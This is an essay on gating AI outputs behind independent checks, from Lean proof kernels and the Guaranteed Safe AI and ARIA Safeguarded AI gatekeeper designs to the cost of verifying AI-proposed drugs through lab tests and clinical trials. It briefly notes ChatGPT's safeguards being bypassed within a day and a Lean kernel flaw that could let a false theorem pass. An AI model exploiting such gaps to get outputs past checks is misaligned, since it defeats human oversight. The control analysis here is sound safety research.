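# When testing an AI-generated candidate costs more than producing it

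## Checking an AI's output instead of trusting the AI

Output gating lets people use an AI system without having to trust it. The system produces an output, such as a proof, a program or the formula of a molecule, which takes effect only if it passes a separate check. Researchers in AI safety value this method because nobody can yet reliably tell, by looking inside a large neural network, whether it will be honest or competent on a given task. A good enough check makes that question less pressing. Gating works best where checking an output takes much less effort than producing it, and mathematics is the standard example. In drug discovery, materials science and other experimental fields, checking often takes more effort than producing. Software can propose thousands of molecules in the time that doctors need to find out whether one helps patients.

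An untrusted system proposes a candidate, meaning a molecule, material, design or hypothesis that may or may not work. A gate (or gatekeeper), which may be a program, a person or an institution such as a drug regulator, then checks it. If the candidate passes, the gate releases it, and someone can run the code or sell the drug. If it fails, the gate withholds it and the system may try again. The check must not rely on the system's own claims, so an essay by the system on why its molecule is safe is not by itself evidence of safety. It must also be impossible to use a candidate before it passes, so reviewers are not acting as a gate if the program they are reading already runs on a live server.

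The main alternative is to test the system beforehand and then trust its outputs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways past its safety precautions within a day of its release. A finite set of test questions covers little of what people will later ask. Gating avoids this problem by checking each output as it comes, but it needs a check that is practical to run every time.

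### Why mathematics is the model case

To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, someone working by hand could try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Checking the answer "83 × 97" takes one multiplication. If the number had two more digits, the longest search by this method would be close to ten times as long, while the multiplication would take only a little longer. The multiplication confirms the factors even if they came from someone dishonest.

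Some tasks are easier to check than to solve. The AI researcher Wei calls this an asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* and gives sudoku as an everyday example. Not all tasks have this asymmetry; checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them.

The asymmetry is far larger for proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols in which every step follows from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, so finding a proof means searching an enormous space. Checking one means going through its steps once. A 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, one of several formal systems, does this in time proportional to the proof's length.

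Better methods can shorten the search for a proof without changing how the proof is checked. If a proof of length 2*n* splits into two halves that a program can find separately, the program searches 2^*n* + 2^*n* strings instead of 2^(2*n*). For *n* = 20, that reduces the search from about a trillion strings to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to help with this kind of splitting.

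The most important checker at present is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the language's design in terms borrowed from cryptography. A person, an automated tool or an AI model searches for a proof and writes it as a "proof term", which serves as a certificate. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves the stated theorem. The reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. Everything outside the kernel counts as untrusted search and can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable.

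Mathematicians now use Lean to check proofs before releasing them. In September 2026 OpenAI published its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a Millennium Prize problem. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company had formulated the whole result in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related problems, released three results with Lean-verified proofs. They held back another because its verification had not finished.

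Freer and Subramanian stress that the kernel cannot check whether the stated theorem is the one its author meant. A subtly wrong definition can lead to a valid proof of something useless, and only a person who understands the purpose will notice. The kernel can also contain errors. Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, found one while proving parts of a Lean checker correct, and Lean (2026) reports that another, fixed in July, could have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. Independent checkers written in other programming languages reduce this risk but don't remove it. Still, specialists can find and fix errors in the kernel's few thousand lines of public code, which is much less work than establishing that the model that wrote the proof is trustworthy.

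Some searches outside formal proof work the same way. In Google's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes programs or constructions and a fixed evaluator scores them. *Pramana* (2026) argues that the correctness of such a loop depends on the evaluator, not the generator. Wei's example of a suitable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. Anyone can measure a proposed answer, regardless of how the model found it.

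### Gatekeepers for AI systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this asymmetry to control AI systems much more capable than people. They divide the work into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans stay in charge of the specification, with AI help. AI may do the other three tasks, but it may not write the proof checker. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would apply the same rule to orders.

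They compare the scheme to drug approval, where a company must satisfy experts at a body such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it may sell a product. The comparison fits the burden of proof, which in both cases falls on whoever wants the release. But it fits the evidence badly, because a drug company sends the FDA the results of trials in people, not a certificate that a computer can check in seconds.

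*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which counts Tegmark and Omohundro among its many authors, sets out a more general architecture. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound on probability showing that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model

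The world model is needed because most safety requirements concern outcomes, and without one a verifier can establish only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and how the car's own components behave, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. The guarantee can apply to a single output or to a whole system, and it holds even if nobody understands the network that produced the output.

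A proof that a plan is safe "relative to the world model" guarantees safety in reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at one in a thousand and *n* at 1,000, even a flawless proof guarantees only about a 37% chance of safety. They expect the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately, and reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down.

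The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build something of this kind. Its programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), used "gatekeeper" for an AI that would work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. AI models would help to write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller simple enough to verify. Trust would rest instead on human experts, who would audit the world model, and on a formally verified proof checker, which would examine the certificates. The thesis listed electricity grids, supply chains and the optimisation of clinical trials as possible demonstrations.

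ARIA has since stopped the programme's machine-learning track because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary commercial models would probably soon have the abilities it was meant to develop. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for that track to tools for formal modelling and proof. Nora Ammann then took over as director. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The £59m programme, which runs to the end of 2027, now puts cybersecurity first. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, with £22m between them, that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure.

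ARIA has moved money towards software, where a certificate can settle more of the question. It gives the speed of AI progress as its reason, and does not say that the idea failed in physical systems. Ammann keeps scientific modelling as a later goal, but suggests that it may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. That is a large concession, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the epidemic.

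### When the claim is about the world

Lung fibrosis is a scarring of the lungs that makes breathing harder as it spreads. A chemist might argue that a molecule slows lung fibrosis in patients because the molecule blocks a certain enzyme, the enzyme drives scarring in patients' lungs, and blocking it at a dose people can tolerate slows the scarring. A formal version of this argument would pass Lean's check, since the conclusion follows from the premises. But the last premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, and Lean's axioms can't show whether it is true.

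Dalrymple and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the premises cannot all be derived from physics. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics, they write, would presumably not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about such things as human cells. Those facts have to come from data and observation. This is in tension with the 2023 paper, in which Tegmark and Omohundro imagined software that would produce only biochemical designs that were provably safe for humans. Any such proof would rely on measurements, so its conclusion could be no more certain than they are.

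*Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) tries to bring machine checking to sciences other than mathematics. It starts from the premise that only mathematics derives its theories from axioms fixed in advance. In the proposed system, an AI states every assumption missing from the human's input, the human approves or rejects each one, and Lean checks the reasoning that follows. This catches faulty logic and shows which assumptions the conclusion depends on. It does not test the assumptions themselves, so a researcher who approves "this enzyme drives scarring in patients" may be wrong.

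The underlying difference is where the evidence comes from. A proof contains the evidence that it is correct, so the untrusted system can do the search and hand over something anyone can inspect. A molecule's formula contains no evidence about its effects in patients, and the system cannot simply attach some, because laboratory results from an untrusted source are also untrusted. Someone else has to gather that evidence, at the expense of whoever runs the gate.

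Checking the fibrosis claim means making the compound, finding volunteers who have the disease, assigning them at random to the drug or a placebo, and measuring their breathing over months. Randomisation is necessary because the disease advances at different speeds in different people, so one patient whose lungs hold steady is very weak evidence that the drug works. This kind of check doesn't fit easily with the definition of gating, under which an output has no effect until it has passed. Some people have to take the drug before anyone can know whether it should pass.

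A check can still give the wrong answer. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI discovery, describes a check by its false-positive rate and its true-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a good candidate. The paper sets the false-positive rate at 0 and the true-positive rate at 1 for a Lean proof, relative to the formal statement. Laboratory experiments and simulations can both reject good molecules and accept bad ones. *NOVA* also allows for hypotheses that nobody can check yet, because the experiments would take years or need instruments that don't exist.

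Wei gives the more everyday example of the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to state but would take years to test on a general population. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), Zitnik and four co-authors make a similar point about biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas a check in mathematics or program search costs almost nothing. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concludes that AI may speed up different disciplines at different rates, depending on how well each can remove its validation bottlenecks.

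How easily an output can be checked doesn't depend only on the subject, though. Some empirical questions are easy to test. For example, you can find out whether a powder dissolves in water by stirring some into a glass. And some judgements in mathematics are hard to automate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes programs that generate conjectures which a computer can test against a table of known objects, but people still have to decide whether a conjecture that passes is interesting.

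Checking a claim therefore depends on the price and reliability of the test it needs. The decisive test is the experiment that is taken to settle whether a candidate works. For a drug it is usually a randomised trial, and for a predicted material it is synthesis followed by identification of the product. A stand-in test is a cheaper measurement or calculation that researchers use in its place, such as a simulation of a molecule binding to a protein or an assay on cells in a dish. The base rate is the share of working candidates among those entering a test. If 10 molecules in a batch of 1,000 would help patients, the base rate is 1%. A low base rate hardly matters when checking proofs, because rejecting 990 bad proofs takes little computer time. Checking drugs by the decisive test alone would mean running 990 trials of molecules that do not work, and some of those would pass by chance.

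## The arithmetic of expensive tests

Suppose a laboratory pays *g* to generate each candidate and *t* to test it, and a share *p* of the candidates (the base rate) really work. Suppose also that the test never makes a mistake. On average the laboratory has to go through 1/*p* candidates to find one that works, and it pays *g* + *t* for each of them, failures included. The average cost of one confirmed success is therefore

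(*g* + *t*) / *p*

Suppose software proposes molecules for $1 each, testing each one costs $10,000, and 1% of the molecules succeed. The laboratory tests 100 molecules per success on average, at $10,001 each, so a success costs $1,000,100. Making the software free would save $100 per success, while halving the price of the test would save $500,000.

Even free generation would cut the bill by no more than *g*/(*g* + *t*), generation's share of the cost of one candidate. When *t* is much larger than *g*, as in this example, that share is close to zero. When *g* is much larger than *t*, generation makes up most of the cost. If the two prices were swapped, so that a candidate cost $10,000 to find and $1 to check, a success would still cost $1,000,100, but a free test would save only $100. The costs of finding and checking a hard mathematical proof are in roughly this proportion.

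The base rate, *p*, matters as much as the price of the test. Doubling *p* to 2% halves the cost of a success, because the laboratory needs an average of 50 experiments instead of 100. It could pay up to $10,002 per candidate for that improvement, instead of $1, and still break even. So where tests are expensive, it can make sense to spend ten thousand times as much on computing for each molecule if that makes the molecule twice as likely to succeed. Producing twice as many molecules of the same quality barely changes the cost of a success.

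Time works in a similar way. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies Amdahl's law, an engineering rule that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a 100-week research project, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project to just over 95 weeks.

### When the test makes mistakes

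Real experiments fail some candidates that work and pass some that don't (duds). Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of working candidates that pass, and the false-positive rate is the share of duds that pass. When few candidates work, even a test with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate passes mostly duds. Given 10,000 candidates at a base rate of 1%, it passes 90 of the 100 that work and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 585 passes, or about 15%, are real, so a gate that released every candidate that passed would release more than five duds for each one that works.

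If the 585 candidates that passed are independently tested again, 81 of the 90 working candidates and about 25 of the 495 duds pass. About 77% of the remaining candidates then work, up from about 15%. The table shows the same 10,000 candidates through three rounds, at the prices used above.

| | Working candidates left | Duds left | Share that work | Total spent | Spent per working candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
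| After one test | 90 | 495 | 15% | $100.0m | $1.11m |
| After a repeat | 81 | 25 | 77% | $105.9m | $1.31m |
| After a third test | 73 | 1 | 98% | $106.9m | $1.47m |

The repeat test adds less than 6% to the total cost because the first round has already removed most of the candidates. It also rejects nine working candidates, which is part of why the cost per working candidate rises by a larger percentage than the total cost.

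Each pass on an independent test multiplies the odds that a candidate works by the test's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 18 to 99 after one pass, and reach 324 to 99 after two. Reducing false positives therefore helps more than raising sensitivity. Even with perfect sensitivity, only 17% of the candidates that passed the first test would work, while lowering its false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 90%.

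All of this depends on the repeat being independent of the first test, which is hard to arrange. For example, a molecule that passes because it glows under the lamp the assay uses to detect activity will glow again in the repeat. If all 495 duds had passed for reasons like that, they would all pass the repeat too, and the share of passes that are real would fall to about 14%. Testing in a second laboratory with a different method costs more than running the same plate again, but it gives much better evidence.

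Making candidates easier to generate can also lower the base rate. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of producing a plausible scientific paper used to act as a rough filter, since few people would work for months on something worthless. AI has weakened that filter without making papers comparably easier to check. Ma is writing about papers, but the same could happen with molecules if people stop thinking hard about which ones to propose. If the base rate in the example fell from 1% to 0.1%, fewer than 2% of first-round passes would be real, and each success would cost ten times as much.

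### When candidates arrive faster than tests

We have assumed so far that the laboratory can buy as many tests as it likes, but usually it can't, because it has a fixed number of benches, instruments and trained staff. Suppose 500 candidates arrive each week and the laboratory can test 50. The queue grows by 450 a week and holds 23,400 candidates after a year. Clearing it would take another nine years, even if no more candidates arrived.

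In that first year the laboratory runs 2,600 tests. With a base rate of 1% and a perfect test, it finds 26 candidates that work, while about 234 others remain untested in the queue. If the software then speeds up tenfold and delivers 5,000 candidates a week, the laboratory still finds 26 a year. The number of discoveries depends on the number of tests and the base rate, so a longer queue helps only if someone can filter or rank the candidates to pick out better ones before testing.

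A long queue is not necessarily bad, then, because nobody has to test every idea, and scientists have always had more ideas than they could follow up. The problem for a gate is the pressure to lower its standard. Ma argues that across the whole system, the resources needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, must not exceed what the community has available. Otherwise the community must turn items away, check them less carefully or make people wait. The preprint server arXiv chose to turn some away. In October 2025 it began requiring survey articles in computer science to have passed peer review elsewhere, because AI had made papers without new results quick to write.

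Ma doubts that better AI will restore the balance by itself. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, and even a better checker has to be applied to each of them in turn. This reasoning is fair for long prose arguments, where a reader has to reconstruct the reasoning. It is less obviously right for laboratory work, where a machine that tests thousands of samples at once can make all of them cheaper to test.

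### Evidence that the bottleneck has moved

The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, also analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. They sorted all three datasets by the same list of scientific tasks to compare what scientists said with what people use AI for.

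The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

Those stages include more than laboratory work. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of respondents placed their constraint in physical experiments or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third. Both shares are well below 44%, so for many scientists the new bottleneck must be some other late stage.

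Checking AI's output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall, for the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. Gamble reports that the share was highest in health and life sciences. Checking a prediction in those fields can mean running the experiment, so the time spent checking is partly the same delay as the laboratory bottleneck.

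Hall points out that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI a lot. The answers are scientists' impressions of their own work, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much of the change AI caused. Scientists whose laboratory had lost its technician would also report a longer backlog. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not look at the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Codreanu suspects many are worth considering. Because *p* is therefore unknown, the growing backlog could consist mainly of poor ideas or could hold discoveries that nobody has made yet. A quarter of the scientists also reported a shrinking backlog, which we would not expect if AI simply produced ideas faster than scientists could test them.

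Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with the survey, although they also come from companies that sell it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions and adds an economic model. According to PyTorchKR's summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gain in biology and chemistry.

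Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap, while refutations still need laboratories and institutions. It says the gap between the two is widening in most disciplines. The essay draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, and borrows its terms from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances through conjectures and refutations. It asks governments to open public research facilities to scientists who want to test computer predictions, and to pay for automated laboratories, but warns that automation can't make a cell line grow faster.

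The essay doesn't measure the gap, and Google DeepMind, which builds systems for generating hypotheses, has an interest in governments paying for the tests. Still, the essay is probably not just advertising, since it dwells on what the company's products can't do. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, by others at the company, similarly warns that without large changes, automating idea generation will just move the backlog to laboratory testing. It proposes markets in which AI agents and people would bid for scarce test capacity.

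### A decade's work in two days

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies how antibiotic resistance spreads between bacteria. Some resistance genes travel on pieces of mobile DNA found in many species, and his team spent most of a decade working out how this DNA gets into such varied hosts. The DNA can make its own protein shell but not the tail that phages, viruses that infect bacteria, use to attach to their hosts. It takes tails from different phages instead, and each kind of tail lets it into different bacteria.

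In 2024, before the team had published its explanation, Penadés described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. According to *Conjecture Machines*, the system returned five possible explanations within two days, with the team's own ranked first. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* is typical of the press coverage.

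That headline compares two different jobs. Penadés's team had to think of the explanation and then show by experiment that it was true, while Co-Scientist only had to generate it. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system's research paper, more carefully describes the result as recapitulating a breakthrough, and reports that the hypothesis matched the main finding of a separate genomic and experimental study. Everyone knew that the first explanation on the list was correct because the team had already tested it. A laboratory starting from nothing would have had five plausible explanations and no way to tell which was right without running experiments.

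The time needed for testing affected even how the system was demonstrated. Macao News (2025), recounting Imperial's press release, reports that Google had asked universities for research questions to try on the system. Imperial picked one that had recently been answered, because validating an answer to a new question might have taken years.

The originality of the hypothesis is also debatable. New Scientist, as quoted by a reader under Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025), reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team about this family of mobile DNA taking phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had already been published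 and that the system had put them together. This was useful, but less of an advance than the headline suggests.

Google DeepMind writes that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. It may well be right, since researchers can spend much of a decade pursuing explanations that turn out to be wrong. In the formula, the benefit would come through *p*, because a good ranking means fewer failed experiments before the successful one. Each experiment would still cost the same. But one success, on a question that Imperial chose because it knew the answer, is weak evidence of how often the top-ranked idea is correct. Estimating that would require counting the failures too.

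*Conjecture Machines* also describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Peltz chose two candidates from his own knowledge of the field, and Co-Scientist chose three. In assays on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and also promoted the growth of new liver cells. This is better evidence of a higher base rate than the Penadés case, because nobody knew the results in advance. But the sample is very small. If two of the five drugs were going to work regardless of who picked them, chance alone would put both on Co-Scientist's list three times in ten. The cell assay is also a stand-in for testing in patients, so whether either drug helps them is still unknown.

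### Where the costs run differently

Generating a candidate can be very expensive. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. Here the generation cost *g* is most of the total, so cheaper or better generation reduces the cost of a success almost in proportion.

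Codreanu told Gamble that even fields that can test their hypotheses entirely on computers are limited by access to computing power and the cost of large simulations. Google DeepMind expects laboratories' total spending on agents to rise even as the price of a given level of ability falls, because the laboratories will give agents longer and harder tasks. This spending could still be worthwhile for an experimental laboratory. If an agent costs $5,000 per candidate and doubles the base rate from 1% to 2%, each success costs about $750,000 instead of $1 million.

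Checking can also take a long time in mathematics. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language, solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in First Proof, a February 2026 challenge. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the system, warns in *Conjecture Machines* of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. Formal checking can settle whether a proof is valid, but mathematicians still need time to understand it, however fast the checking software runs.

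The formula is also too pessimistic because it treats every failed test as pure waste, when failures can show where not to look next. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a model for hydrothermal synthesis, in which chemists make materials by reacting ingredients in hot water under pressure. The model learned from old laboratory records that included failed reactions. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that experts chose, so each successful reaction took about 12% fewer attempts. The gain is modest because the experts were already doing well. There is more room for improvement when only 1% of attempts succeed.

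Most important, the price of a test can fall sharply. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall of more than 100,000-fold. If the $10,000 experiment in the first example became 100,000 times cheaper, it would cost ten cents. A success would then cost $110 instead of $1 million, and generation would go from a negligible share of that cost to about nine-tenths of it.

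Sequencing became cheap because engineers found ways to read huge numbers of DNA fragments side by side in one machine. Some other measurements have become cheaper in the same way. Ding describes one project that produced about 776,000 usable measurements of protein folding stability under consistent conditions, and another that gathered chemical measurements on about two million RNA sequences. Neither project could have been done one tube at a time. So *t* is not fixed by nature, and a field with expensive tests today may not always have them.

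These methods answer only some questions, however. Sequencing can show whether a patient carries a particular mutation, but not whether a drug will help that patient. A protein that folds stably may still do nothing useful in the body. As *Agentic Economies* points out, the cost of developing a drug rose while sequencing became cheaper, and clinical trials were a major reason for the rise. One machine can sequence millions of DNA fragments at once, but a trial needs a volunteer for each measurement and must last long enough for the disease to improve or worsen.

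## Clinical trials as the most expensive test

Before selling a new drug, a company has to test it in cells and animals, run three phases of trials in people and persuade a regulator that the results are good enough. Passing each step usually lets the company give the drug to more people. Phase 3 trials cost far more than any earlier step, so a company saves a lot of money by rejecting a bad candidate early.

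### From molecule to approval

In preclinical work, researchers first test the molecule in cells and animals to see whether it is safe enough to try in people. In the United States, the company sends the results and a plan for its first trial to the FDA, which has 30 days to review them and can stop the trial from starting.

The FDA's *Step 3* guide describes the phases of clinical trials. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows how the body handles the drug and how much people can tolerate. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and researchers look for side effects and early signs of benefit. The FDA warns that these trials are too small to show whether the drug helps. Phase 3 trials, with 300 to 3,000 patients, are large enough to show this and are usually the decisive test.

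The table gives typical figures for each stage. Most come from Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which uses trial contracts and FDA records from 2000 to 2018. The pass rates from phase 1 onwards come from Chancellor (2024), *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which covers nearly 11,000 development programmes between 2014 and 2023.

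| Stage | Question | People per trial | Time | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Is it safe enough to try in people? | none | 31 months | $11.8m | 68% |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 51 | 28 months | $7.1m | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 235 | 34 months | $21.0m | 28% |
| Phase 3 | Does it help patients, and does it cause rarer harms? | 630 | 38 months | $89.3m | 55% |
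| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | none | 16 months | $2.6m | 92% |

A drug usually goes through two or three trials in each phase, so about 2,500 people take part before it is approved. The stages overlap, but the process still takes nearly ten years from the start of preclinical work.

Multiplying the last four pass rates shows that only 6.7% of the drugs entering phase 1 reach the market. For each approval, about 15 drugs enter phase 1, seven enter phase 2 and two enter phase 3.

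These rates reflect commercial decisions as well as whether drugs work, because companies also drop drugs they no longer expect to make money. The share of drugs passing phase 1 fell from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that companies now often enrol patients in phase 1 and look for early signs that the drug is working. Dropping a weak drug at that point avoids the cost of phases 2 and 3, so part of the fall may reflect better decisions. Phase 3 pass rates have also dipped, which is harder to justify because failures there waste the most money.

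### Why a trial cannot be made small

Suppose 30% of patients improve with the existing treatment, and researchers hope a new drug will raise that to 40%. If they gave each treatment to ten people, they would expect three to improve with the old one and four with the new one. A difference of one patient could easily be luck, so they need groups large enough that luck alone would rarely produce the difference they see.

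Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of patients in each group:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of patients who improve in the two groups. *z*₁ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm. It is 1.96 at the usual standard of 5% two-sided significance, where a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a "significant" difference in one direction or the other. *z*₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

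For rates of 40% and 30%, the terms in square brackets are 0.24 and 0.21, which add up to 0.45. Dividing by 0.1² gives 45, and multiplying by 2.8² gives about 350 patients in each group. If the drug raises the rate only to 35%, the same calculation gives about 1,370 in each group, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a phase 3 trial at about $53,000 per patient. At that price, the smaller of these trials would cost about $37 million and the larger about $146 million. *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* gives a range of $19 million to $200 million for published estimates of the cost of a single phase 3 trial, and both figures fall within it.

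The formula doesn't depend on how researchers found the molecule. If AI cut the cost of designing it from $10 million to $1, the trials would still need 350 and 1,370 patients per group. A more effective drug could be tested in a smaller trial. If it helped 50% of patients instead of 40%, about 90 per group would be enough. But researchers have to choose the size of the trial before they know how well the drug works. If they enrolled 90 per group and the true rate was 40%, they would miss the benefit about seven times in ten.

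A useless drug has a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, of seeming to help in a single trial. In its guide, the FDA asks for adequate data from two large controlled trials before a company applies for approval, although it can accept one trial with other supporting evidence. Requiring two successes cuts a useless drug's chance to one in 1,600, but it doubles the number of patients. As with the repeat tests described earlier, some good drugs also fail. If each trial has 80% power, only 64% of good drugs would pass both. Raising the power of each trial to 90% increases that to 81%, but adds about 120 patients to every group.

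Even when a drug works so well that researchers could show its benefit in a few dozen people, they still need a large trial to check for rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take it for researchers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

### Limits that money does not remove

A 700-patient trial needs people who have the disease, meet the entry criteria, can get to a trial centre and agree to be randomly assigned a treatment. If 20 hospitals each enrol one patient a month, finding them takes nearly three years. Finding 2,740 patients at that rate takes more than eleven years. The company can pay more hospitals to join, but those hospitals may be competing for the same patients.

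Trial enrolment times rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, according to an executive at the trial company IQVIA writing in Applied Clinical Trials (*Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026). Some trials take much longer to enrol. Generate Biomedicines, which used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma, plans two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that the first patient received the antibody in January 2026 and that full enrolment should come in the first half of 2028.

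More candidates make the shortage of trial volunteers worse. If AI produces ten promising drugs for one disease, testing them in separate trials of 700 patients each would require 7,000 volunteers. Testing all ten against a shared comparison group would still require about 3,850. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* adds that AI may lead to treatments for ever narrower groups of patients. Each trial would then have to recruit from a smaller pool.

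Ethics also limits trials, because a doctor who knows that one treatment is better can't let chance give a patient the other. Trials usually randomise patients only when experts are uncertain or divided about which treatment is better, a condition the philosopher Benjamin Freedman called "clinical equipoise" in 1987. Where a good treatment already exists, the comparison group normally has to receive it instead of a placebo. The difference between the groups is then smaller, so the trial needs more patients to detect it.

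Under this condition, if experts came to trust an AI system's predictions enough, they could no longer justify giving half the patients a placebo. But they would have no good reason to trust it that much until many of its predictions had held up in trials, so for now the problem is hypothetical.

The pace of the disease also limits how short a trial can be. A drug that slows a disease over five years can't show its full effect in five weeks. Extra patients can sometimes replace extra time. For example, 10,000 people followed for one year will have about as many heart attacks as 2,000 people followed for five. Extra patients don't help if the drug takes four years to start working, or if its worst side effect takes four years to appear. Researchers can sometimes measure an earlier sign, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, but that sign may not correctly predict the drug's effect on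 the disease.

Some trials produce results quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main COVID-19 vaccine trial in late July 2020 and had a clear result by early November, because more than 40,000 people volunteered and infections were common. The cost per patient also varies. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* describes a trial in more than 14,000 people with diabetes that cost nearly $250 million, or up to $18,000 per patient. ALLHAT, a simpler trial of blood-pressure drugs in 42,000 patients, cost $120 million, or less than $3,000 per patient, but still took seven years.

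### What an approved drug costs

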